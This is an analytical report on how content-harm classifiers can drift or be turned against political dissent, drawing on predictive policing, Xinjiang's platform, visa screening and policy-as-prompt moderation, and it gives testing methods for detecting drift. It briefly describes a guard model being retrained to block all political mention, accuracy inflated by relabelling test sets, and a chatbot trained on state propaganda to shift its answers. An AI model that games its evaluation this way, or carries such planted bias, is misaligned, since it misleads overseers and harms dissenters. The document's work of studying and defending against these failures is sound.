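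A later review of people graded green removed 488 whom no current information linked to gang activity, according to the Greater London Authority (2021). The force stopped using the Matrix in February 2024. Ffrench and Whitfield report that its replacement has a time limit and that police don't share it with partner agencies, which fixes two of the main faults. They also report that 67% of the people on it are Black. The force could not explain that figure, though the figure alone doesn't establish bias.

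### Recent evaluations and withdrawals

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared predictive software in Baltimore with the older practice of sending patrols to past crime hot spots. Both developed feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate in the short term, but it amplified bias faster. In some simulations the police over-policed white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and the crimes in the data.

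Getting rid of the software would not necessarily end the feedback loop, because human planners who rely on the same records can create it too. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh similarly argued for comparing these tools with the alternatives. Another speaker, Renée Cummings, stressed that the risk depends on the response to a forecast. Better street lighting may do little harm, while unlawful searches can do a lot.

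The benefits look smaller in stricter tests. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a randomised RAND trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime. The most favourable study, from 2015, was based on the Los Angeles trial, and several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol. Los Angeles dropped the software in 2020, and the European Union has since banned some kinds of crime prediction.

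Police forces are still moving both towards and away from data-driven policing. Amin (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that five forces in England's East Midlands are leaving a data pilot with the American company Palantir, after the regional unit in charge decided not to continue it. In the United States, the news site 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records and pass leads to local police, according to a September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. If the units learn only from those stops, they will never find out how often searching randomly chosen drivers would have turned up as much.

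### If the patrols were reading messages

A harm classifier could develop the same loop even if nobody intended to target a movement, unlike China's policing platform in Xinjiang, where the targeting is intentional. Suppose two protest movements each write 100,000 messages a month to a chatbot, and a careful reader would mark 1% of each movement's messages as threatening. The company's reviewers can read 20,000 of these messages a month. After trouble at a march, they take 60% of them from the first movement. They also become slightly more suspicious of that movement and mark 1.2% of the messages they read from it as threatening, compared with 1% for the second. Each month, the company divides the reading between the movements in proportion to how many messages from each were marked as threatening the month before.

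| | Read from first movement | Read from second movement | Marked as threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12,000 | 8,000 | 224 |
| After 6 months | about 16,300 | about 3,700 | 233 |
| After 12 months | about 18,600 | about 1,400 | 237 |

After a year, 93% of the messages reviewers read come from the first movement, though exactly the same share of each movement's messages is threatening. Reviewers are now much less likely to notice an attacker in the second movement, because they read only about 1,400 of its messages instead of 8,000. If they had treated the movements alike, the split would have stayed at its original 60–40.

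These marked messages then become training data. About 94% of the examples of threats come from the first movement, so a classifier could learn to treat that movement's slogan as a proxy for danger. The slogan will look like a strong warning sign if the company stores only the threats and takes its harmless examples from elsewhere. The risk is smaller if the company also stores the messages that reviewers read and cleared, because only 1.2% of the first movement's messages were marked, hardly more than the second's 1%.

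The mathematics and simulations show that such a loop can form in place-based policing when a system learns mainly from what patrols discover, but not how often this has happened in real cities. For political speech, even the basic loop is an inference, and the figures above are invented. A real company would probably not divide its reviewers' time by political movement, so the bias would have to enter through words, hashtags or a watchlist of accounts.

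A threat label on a political message is a reviewer's judgement, which makes it more like a drug arrest than a burglary report, and so more exposed to the feedback loop. Users can also report messages, but a movement's opponents can organise to do so, which burglary victims have little reason to do. However, unread messages usually stay on the company's servers for a time, so the company can go back and check what it missed, which police can't do with a drug sale that nobody saw.

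### Reading messages that nobody flagged

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of messages regardless of their score. The company shouldn't tell reviewers why a message is in their queue. With 10,000 random messages from each movement, it could estimate a threat rate of about 1% to within roughly 0.2 percentage points, enough to expose a classifier that treats one movement as ten times more threatening than another.

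Random sampling corrects the selection of material for review, but it doesn't correct reviewers' biased judgments. In the example above, it would bring the first movement's share of marked threats down to about 55% rather than 50%, because reviewers would still be more suspicious of that movement. Hiding names and slogans from reviewers, where the meaning is clear without them, would help reduce the remaining bias.

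A simple random sample is also unlikely to find very rare dangers. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a sample of 10,000 users will miss every attacker 99 times out of 100. The company can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling high-scoring conversations at a higher rate. It might read every conversation that scores above 0.6, one in ten between 0.3 and 0.6, and one in 10,000 below that. It would then count each conversation it reads from the middle group as ten and each from the lowest group as 10,000. This is the same weighting that corrects the police records.

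Reviewing the sample intrudes on people's privacy, and almost everyone in it will have done nothing to attract attention. Removing names before review reduces the intrusion. But the company needs a way to restore them if a reviewer finds a real plan to kill someone, and it should record each time it restores them.

### Keeping enforcement out of the labels

A company should not treat an earlier flag, a ban or a police referral as proof that a message was harmful. Each partly reflects where the company was already looking, just as the arrests used in Chicago's scores partly reflect where police were looking. The company can instead have people label messages without knowing what happened to the accounts, and train the classifier on those labels.

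This throws away some useful information, because people who have been violent before are more likely to be violent again. A company could keep an outcome that someone outside the loop has established, such as a weapon found at the user's home. Even these outcomes need care, since police find weapons only in the homes they search. Using them to test the classifier would be safer than letting them raise the scores of everyone who writes similarly.

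### Letting old flags expire

Deleting flags after a set time mainly protects individuals. It would have helped people in Chicago who kept their scores after years without an arrest. Deletion alone won't stop the feedback loop, because the urn model of Oakland discarded old crimes and still produced a runaway loop. An active political movement draws new flags as fast as the old ones expire.

Deletion also has to cover every copy. When some London boroughs removed people from the Gangs Matrix, officers kept those people's details on informal lists of "gang associates" on their own drives. After closing the Matrix, the Metropolitan Police planned to keep the data for 12 months, solely to answer people who asked what the force held about them, and then destroy it. A company could do the same to give users time to see a flag and challenge it before the company deletes the evidence.

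The hard part is choosing how long to keep a flag. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the shooting, so a rule that erased every flag after six months would have erased the flag on that account before the attack. A company could let a flag for angry language expire within weeks and keep one for a stated plan or a search for weapons much longer. To extend a flag, a reviewer should have to point to something new that the user wrote or did, not just to the fact that the account was already under watch.

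## Existing classifiers turned on political opponents

People in power can turn a harm classifier on their opponents even while it works as its designers intended. Suppose a company builds a classifier that accurately finds threats against politicians. A ministry might take over the company, or an official might add calls for unlawful protest to the list of harms. Someone might run the classifier on the public posts of everyone who went to a march. Flags that used to go only to bodyguards might also be sent to the immigration office, much as London's police shared the Gangs Matrix with outside bodies. A new owner, category, data source or recipient adds no error to the model, so an accuracy test won't reveal the change.

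### Xinjiang's policing platform

Police in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Chinese Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick people to investigate. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced in 2016 that it would build software to predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour. The government cited real violence. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, notes that riots in 2009 killed nearly 200 people and that Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians from 2013 onwards.

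Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform. A Berlin security company, Cure53, took the app apart. The researchers had no password and didn't connect to the police servers, so they could see what the app told officials to do but not how the central system weighed its data. The process they reconstructed goes roughly like this:

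1. Checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations, electricity meters and other sources send data to the central system, which links it to each person's identity card number.
2. The system looks for anything out of the ordinary. Many of its rules seem to be simple conditions, such as "if the driver isn't the car's registered owner, investigate".
3. An order to investigate arrives on an official's phone.
4. The official questions the person or their relatives, picks an explanation from a menu, and records whether the police should look further. For unusual electricity use, the choices include renovation, farming and "no explanation".

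The app also has a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. A few have an obvious link to violence, such as people who know how to make explosives. Others include people who seldom use their front door, have given up their smartphone, or have collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". One type comes close to listing dissent itself, since it covers people who, for no apparent reason, stay away from activities organised by the local government or the Communist Party.

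Officials must also record whether people use any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and Skype. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that the phone came with the app installed, and she sent a receipt for it, but the authorities soon took him to a "political education" camp. A more accurate system wouldn't have helped him, because WhatsApp was on his phone.

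In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious", according to a secret bulletin that ICIJ obtained. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, as The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports. Under the instructions in the leaked documents, officials had to detain anyone they could not clear of suspicion. The diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia had the same fault, because in both cases living an ordinary life could not clear anyone.

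The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and said there had been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang in three years. Outsiders can't check the claim about incidents. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the platform found terrorists, because detaining a large part of the population could reduce violence however the police chose whom to detain.

Another leak suggests that few of the detainees were dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged and officials had detained. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about 10% of them, and did not accuse even these people of committing, inciting or plotting violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed because she had received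 four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. The list covers only part of one prefecture and came from an anonymous source, though Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the people on it as close relatives.

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch how its use had widened. At first, the official said, authorities arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or joined riots. Then every area received a quota, and authorities began arresting drunks and people who argued with their neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. Later, exhausted officials asked leading questions and reported that everything was fine. Human review did little to correct the system at either stage.

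By 2018 and 2019, the platform's flags and data had also reached officials who used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people for factory work elsewhere in China. Human Rights Watch doubts that fighting terrorism was ever the central aim. If it is right, the platform had a broad political purpose from the start, and the official's account describes how its use grew rather than how a sound tool went wrong.

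### Student visas in the United States

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". It would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The dispute is over what officials counted as support, since screening visa holders for links to terrorism is normal for a government.

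The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and other academic groups sued. Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project that tracks court cases, summarises their claim that the programme used AI to flag speech critical of Israel. But the trial's findings about how names were chosen mostly concerned people reading lists. *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a related case, sets out those findings.

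Investigators formed a "Tiger Team" to review about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a private website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names and sent these to senior officials. Peter Hatch, who oversaw the analysis, received no definition of "supporting terrorist organisations". John Armstrong, who drafted recommendations to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called "a common understanding in our culture". In the cases of the arrested students, officials cited protests, social media posts and opinion articles. None of the reports on these students relied on violence or material support for terrorism.

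The best-documented part of this case involved a new data source and a new recipient, with little or no AI. A website made to expose campus activists became a source of names for deportation. Software could do the same search far faster and on many more people, which is the concern behind a separate lawsuit by three unions. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search visa holders' posts for views it dislikes, including criticism of American institutions and remarks that officials think make light of Charlie Kirk's murder. It also describes union members deleting accounts and avoiding protests. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

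The government holds that a visa is a privilege. In *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*, Kreighbaum quotes a State Department spokesman who said the department was "under no obligation to allow foreign aliens to come to our country" and spread hate or incite violence. That is a strong argument about whom to admit, but a weaker one for deporting someone already living in the country over an opinion article.

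The courts have so far sided with the students and academics. In September 2025 Judge William Young in Massachusetts ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment, and in January 2026 he ordered a remedy for members of the two groups that had sued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge slows deportations for foreign students who are suing Trump*, a member who meets certain conditions gets an automatic pause in deportation proceedings, and the court presumes that the government acted in retaliation. The government appealed, and the AAUP was still filing briefs in August (AAUP, 2026). That month the California court held that two immigration provisions are unconstitutional when officials apply them to protected speech.

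These rulings protect people from deportation over what they have said, but they don't stop the government from collecting and scoring their posts. The unions want a court to end the alleged surveillance programme and bar the use of what it has gathered.

### Banned accounts and a leaked dataset

OpenAI has published several reports on users, apparently linked to the Chinese state, who asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance tools. The first, *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), describes users who wrote sales pitches and corrected code with ChatGPT for software that monitored social media. According to AP (2025), the users claimed that the software could collect real-time data on anti-China protests in Western countries and pass it to the Chinese authorities. The software ran on other companies' models, so banning the accounts ended ChatGPT's help with the code but did not shut the software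 down.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two requests that show how easily a security category can expand. One user wanted a project plan for a social media "probe" that would scan platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok for extremist speech and also for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted a proposal for a model that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people, but never defined "high-risk". Other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information.

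OpenAI's reports are good evidence that people wanted such systems but weak evidence that anyone ran them. OpenAI says that the accounts appeared to belong to individuals rather than whole institutions, that the users asked for proposals rather than monitoring, and that it couldn't confirm that any government body had used the tools. It can also see only its own customers, and it chooses which cases to publish. Similar requests have continued. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another set of accounts, likely from China, that sought help designing monitoring systems.

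A leaked dataset shows more directly how a censorship system works. It contained 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for a language model to rank them by sensitivity. TechCrunch found that the instructions covered any political satire, anything about "Taiwan politics" and a wide range of military matters. The model had to immediately flag any historical analogy used to comment on current political figures.

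Global Voices (2025) explains that such systems take over slow, expensive work done by tens of thousands of people employed to monitor public opinion. An older system might look for banned words, but someone who mocks a leader by writing about a long-dead emperor may not use any. A language model is much more likely to detect this kind of criticism.

### One sentence in a prompt

The leaked instructions are an example of what researchers call policy-as-prompt, in which a classifier reads its definition of harm each time it runs. To add a category to a conventional classifier, by contrast, a company has to write guidelines, hire annotators, collect thousands of labels and retrain the model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as an instruction, a policy and the content to judge, joined into one text. The model then estimates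 the probability that the content violates the policy.

Suppose the policy reads "Flag messages in which the writer states an intention to injure someone." The earlier post about standing in the road on Monday would probably pass. If an official adds "Also flag messages that urge people to disobey the government", the same model will probably flag the post a minute later, without new labels or training. Both *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describe this flexibility as the method's main attraction. It does benefit honest operators, who can respond to a new kind of scam the same day.

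New data sources can be just as easy to add. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* includes the user's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. An operator could add the user's group memberships with one more line in the prompt if they had access to the data.

The old method also provided an unintended safeguard because a company needed hundreds of annotators to label a new category. All of them learned what it was looking for, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. A former FBI agent exposed the Richmond memo on traditionalist Catholics in that way. When a prompt defines the category instead, the person who writes it may be the only one who knows about it.

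The supplier of a hosted model keeps some control because it can close a customer's account, but it can't do this with open weights, which are model files that anyone can download. In October 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy its user writes. Users can also retrain such models, as the developer of VirbiusGuard did when he turned a Qwen3Guard model into one that blocks any mention of politics. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers became more favourable to Beijing. The experiment used an old chatbot rather than a harm classifier, but any government could easily collect that many examples.

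On the other hand, a written policy is much easier to inspect than learned weights. An auditor or a judge can read a prompt, compare it with last month's version and ask who added the sentence about disobedience, but nobody can open a conventional classifier and find the line that makes it flag a movement's posts. Majumdar and colleagues also had their models quote the exact policy text behind each decision, including decisions to leave a post alone. Quotes like these would show a reviewer if thousands of flags were based on the disobedience clause.

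This advantage has limits. The passage a model quotes may not be the reason for its decision. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same content, so two policies that look the same to a lawyer may flag different people. An auditor also depends on the operator to hand over the policy it really uses. A written policy makes political misuse easier both to start and to prove, and which effect matters more depends on whether anyone outside can see the text.

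### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a supplier can limit what a government does with its model. Anthropic's model, Claude, is general-purpose, but a user can use it as a harm classifier by giving it a policy and a set of messages to check against it.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

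The government argues that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, calls this the central point of the case. There is also a democratic argument for this view, because Anthropic's executives are unelected, while voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful programme.

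Anthropic argues that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. It is also reasonable for the company to want a separate limit on surveillance, because "all lawful purposes" permits any surveillance the law allows. American agencies can, for example, buy some personal data from brokers when they might need a warrant to demand it, and such purchases are far more useful with a model that can read all the data.

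The department used two legal powers, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

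On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

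So far a supplier has been able to refuse a use of its own model, but with serious consequences. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect it from punishment for refusing. The Pentagon could still buy a model from a company that accepts its terms, or download one with open weights.

### Technical and contractual limits

An operator can make political misuse harder with four fairly ordinary controls. Each has someone who can override it.

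| Limit | What it can stop | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | One employee or officer changing the policy or looking up an opponent | The operator's managers, or a government that controls them |
| Unalterable log of policy changes | A quiet change that nobody can trace later | The operator, by running a second copy outside the log |
| Keeping little data | A search of old messages for a new purpose | The operator, by keeping data longer, or a court or legislature that orders it to |
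| Terms of use | A customer using a hosted model for a banned purpose | The supplier, by changing or ignoring its terms, or the customer, by switching models |

Restricted access could mean requiring two people from different departments to approve any policy change and letting reviewers open only the conversations assigned to them. These rules can stop a rogue employee, but not an order from the top. On Xinjiang's platform, officials also needed a superior's approval to see someone's full profile, and the app recorded officials' locations and scored their work. These controls made officials obey but did not protect the people they investigated.

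A log of policy changes is more useful if outsiders hold part of it. Whenever someone edits the policy, the system records the old text, the new text, the time and who approved the change. It then calculates a short code, called a hash, from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Altering an old entry would change its hash and every later one, so an auditor who receives the latest hash each day can detect if the operator rewrites the history. The log should also cover the threshold, the data sources and the list of recipients, because changing any of these can change the system's purpose even if the policy stays the same.

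A log can't prevent a change to a classifier, and an operator can record a false reason for the change. Logs are most useful where a court, a regulator or a free press can act on what they show. A government that openly wants to find dissidents, as in Xinjiang, has no reason to hide the log entry.

A supplier can enforce its terms of use only while it can see what customers are doing and is willing to lose their business. OpenAI could ban the users who wanted a monitoring tool, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) acknowledges that such operations seldom use only one platform. A licence for open weights can prohibit the same uses, but the supplier may never learn that a ministry has broken it. Contracts with state customers could at least require notice before a new use and let the supplier withdraw, though the Anthropic case shows how a government may respond.

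Of the four safeguards, only keeping little data still protects people after a hostile owner takes over. New management can immediately rewrite the policy and dismiss the auditor, but it can't search conversations the company has already deleted. This protection depends on courts and lawmakers leaving the deletion schedule alone. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. Statutes on police files can also impose limits on the police side. However, deletion can also erase an early warning like the one about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

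## Testing a classifier for political drift

Unlike a change of owner or recipient, political drift changes a classifier's scores, so an engineer can measure it. Measuring it requires a fixed collection of lawful political texts, a few hundred matched pairs, a collection of harmful texts, and working copies of the old and new models. The statistics are simple, and most of the effort goes into choosing and labelling the texts.

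### Building a protected-speech test set

Developers already test for false alarms, but seldom on politics. XSTest, a widely used test set, has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses it to check whether a guard model reacts to alarming words regardless of context. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, other developers' guard models scored between 63.4 and 94.7 out of 100 on replies to XSTest prompts. But none of XSTest's ten types of harmless prompt covers political anger, so a model could score well on the test and still flag a furious post about a pension cut.

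An engineer could build a protected-speech test set in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as protected. Local law is a poor guide, because in a country that bans criticism of the king it would remove that criticism from the test. A workable rule is peaceful political expression that neither threatens serious harm nor urges anyone to cause it.
2. Collect texts that people really wrote, such as posts, petitions, letters to representatives, chants and messages to chatbots. Take them from speakers of each language instead of translating them from English, and include opposing sides of every dispute.
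3. Add hard cases on purpose: satire, news reports that quote a threat, replies that repeat abuse in order to condemn it, angry exaggeration, and calls to march or sign something.
4. Ask people who disagree politically to label each text separately. Keep the texts that a clear majority on every side considers harmless, and put the disputed ones in a separate file.
5. Freeze the set and hide half of it from the team that trains the model, which could otherwise teach the model the answers. Add new texts each year as a separate set, so that the old one stays comparable.

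The tone and form of the test texts matter as much as their topics. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers asked ChatGPT about 100 topics in five styles, from "conservative charged" through neutral to "liberal charged", and found that more neutral questions got more neutral answers. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found most chatbots more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post in a user's voice. A test set of calm essays would therefore miss much of the speech that a classifier is most likely to misjudge.

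Labelers also disagree much more often about political texts. When Civelli and colleagues had models judge texts as 400 invented personas, at least one persona dissented on 41 to 48% of general texts, depending on the model, but on 84 to 96% of posts attacking political groups. These personas were simulated extremists, so a human panel should agree more often, but a company should still expect to discard many candidates in step 4. The remaining texts will be easier to classify than real political speech, so the results will probably understate the classifier's error rate on borderline cases.

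### Changing only the politics

A matched-pair test asks whether the classifier would have given the same text a different score if it had come from the other side. One pair might consist of the same angry sentence about two ministers, one who closed a coal mine and one who opened it. If a₁ is the score of the first pair's version A, b₁ the score of its version B, and so on for n pairs, the average score gap is:

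G = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)] ÷ n

Four invented pairs show why G alone isn't enough.

| Pair | Version A | Version B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | +0.16 |

The average gap is only 0.07, but with a threshold of 0.6, the system flags two of the four texts in version A and none in version B. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an engineer should report the average gap regardless of direction (0.10 here) and the number of pairs in which the system flags only one version. A real test needs hundreds of pairs. If individual gaps typically vary by about 0.15, 400 pairs will estimate the average gap to within about 0.015.

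*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services by swapping identity terms in 25,738 artificial sentence pairs and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. A political test would swap parties or causes instead. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average compared with its majority counterpart, but the broader label for LGBTQ+ people raised them by only 0.05. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. The gaps were generally larger in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score near the maximum and have little room to rise. A political test should therefore also rely mainly on harmless pairs.

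Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to politics. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four moderation services on 1,147 comments from left- and right-leaning Reddit forums. When they had a language model paraphrase the comments, the share flagged changed by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the service. Some of that change was justified, but only 16 of 100 harmful comments they checked had become harmless. An engineer should therefore write each pair in several wordings and check that the gap between the two sides is larger than the gap between two wordings of the same view.

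The best recent design adds a third version of each request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The four large Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. The result for the invented place shows that unfamiliar place names don't explain the high refusal rate for China. The four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so this sensitivity isn't confined to models from Chinese companies.

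Liu and colleagues also varied the user's goal. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government. A test set containing only opinions would have missed many of these refusals. The experiment measured chatbot refusals, and a classifier's flags might follow a different pattern.

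Huff and Lucas tested language models on a task closer to a harm classifier's. According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), they found that the models were more likely to call a hypothetical incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if Christian or left-wing.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Suppose a company runs the old and new versions of its classifier on a test set of 2,000 protected-speech texts. The old version flags 20 and the new one flags 40.

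| | New model flags | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model flags | 15 | 5 |
| Old model passes | 25 | 1,955 |

The two models treat 1,970 of the texts alike, and these reveal nothing about the direction of the change. The evidence lies in the other 30, of which the new model newly flagged 25 and released 5. If the two versions were equally strict, each of these 30 texts would be as likely to have moved one way as the other. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split departs from that:

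(25 − 5)² ÷ (25 + 5) = 400 ÷ 30 = 13.3

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 13.3 only about three times in 10,000. The false positive rate on lawful political texts has risen from 1% to 2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. A platform that screens ten million such texts a day would wrongly flag about 100,000 more of them daily.

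The formula is unreliable when only a handful of decisions change, and an exact calculation needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. A set of 200 texts would therefore probably miss this drift. Two thousand variations on 50 sentences are much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate texts. An engineer who tests 20 movements one by one should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level, so the threshold for each should rise to about 9.1.

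The next step is to check whether the new model has become stricter about everything. Suppose the company also has 2,000 harmless texts that aren't political. The new model flags 8 that the old one didn't and clears 6 that the old one flagged, so the share flagged rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. The political rate then rose by 0.9 points more than the non-political one, give or take about 0.65, so a general increase in strictness doesn't explain the change.

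The non-political comparison texts should be as heated as the political ones, such as rants about referees, landlords and former partners, with a similar spread of scores under the old model. If they are recipes and holiday plans, which score near zero, even a large cut in the threshold would flag angry posts about ministers and none of the comparison texts, so a general change could be mistaken for political drift.

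Someone then has to read the 25 newly flagged texts. If 21 come from one movement that wrote half the set, the model has probably become biased against that movement. If they come evenly from all sides, the model now flags political texts more often in general, which is still political drift.

### Checking that the model still finds harm

A classifier that flagged nothing would pass every test described so far. Google's Perspective, one of the services that Hartmann and colleagues examined, came close to that on a set of subtle, mostly machine-written hate speech. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

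The engineer therefore also needs a set of truly harmful texts, including threats from every political side, and should compare the models' recall, the share of harmful texts each one catches. Suppose there are 500 such texts. If the old model catches 400 and the new one 402, the new model flags more lawful speech but catches almost no more harm. If the new model catches 450, it has not drifted in the sense used here, because it finds more harm, and the company faces a trade-off. Among a million political messages with 100 real threats, the new model would catch ten more threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 more people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who are wrongly flagged.

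The engineer can also compare the models at equal recall by raising the new model's threshold until it catches 400 harmful texts, as the old one did, and then counting the lawful texts it still flags. If the count falls back to 20, the company can fix the problem by raising the threshold. If it stays near 40, the new model is worse than the old one at telling lawful texts from harmful ones.

Some developers already test both kinds of error on political material. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests about elections, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Scores that high suggest the prompts were fairly easy, and a test that every model passes can't show much drift. *Safety for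 Whom?* (2026) uses a more demanding design for requests about political persuasion. It measures harmful compliance and false refusals separately, and includes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that the model hasn't seen in training.

### New model, new messages or new rules

A company that tracks only its monthly total of flags can't tell political drift from data drift, in which the messages change but the model doesn't. In an election year, people write more angrily, and a slogan that meant nothing in March may be common by October. To tell the two kinds of drift apart, the company needs to keep the old model and run both the old and new versions on labelled samples of lawful political messages from each of the months being compared. The samples must include messages that neither model flagged.

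| | Messages from March | Messages from October |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| New model | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The company's records would show only the total rise from 1.0% to 2.8%. Of that 1.8-point rise, 0.5 points come from the change in messages, since the old model also flags more in October. Another 1.0 point comes from the new model, which flags more even on the March messages. The last 0.3 points arise because the new model does especially badly on the new messages. Data drift hurts dissenters just as much, but fixing it requires fresh examples of how people now talk. Returning to the old model would fix only part of the problem.

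Changes to the classifier's definitions also need testing for political drift. The log of policy changes should number each version of the taxonomy, and every flag should record which versions of the taxonomy, model and threshold produced it. If the classifier reads its policy from a prompt, an engineer can then run the same model with the old and new wording and see within minutes how many protected texts the new wording flags.

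The company must not relabel the protected-speech test set to match the new definition. If it adds "calls to disobey the government" to the taxonomy and then marks such calls as harmful in the test, the model's measured accuracy will rise as the model flags more protesters. VirbiusGuard's 98.2% accuracy came from this kind of relabeling. The company can remove a text it decides never belonged in the set, but it should record the removal and publish the result with and without that text.

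A classifier can change even when the definition it applies stays the same. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples in a balanced training set led its guard model to label some borderline texts safe that it had previously labeled unsafe. A version record should therefore include the mix of training data.

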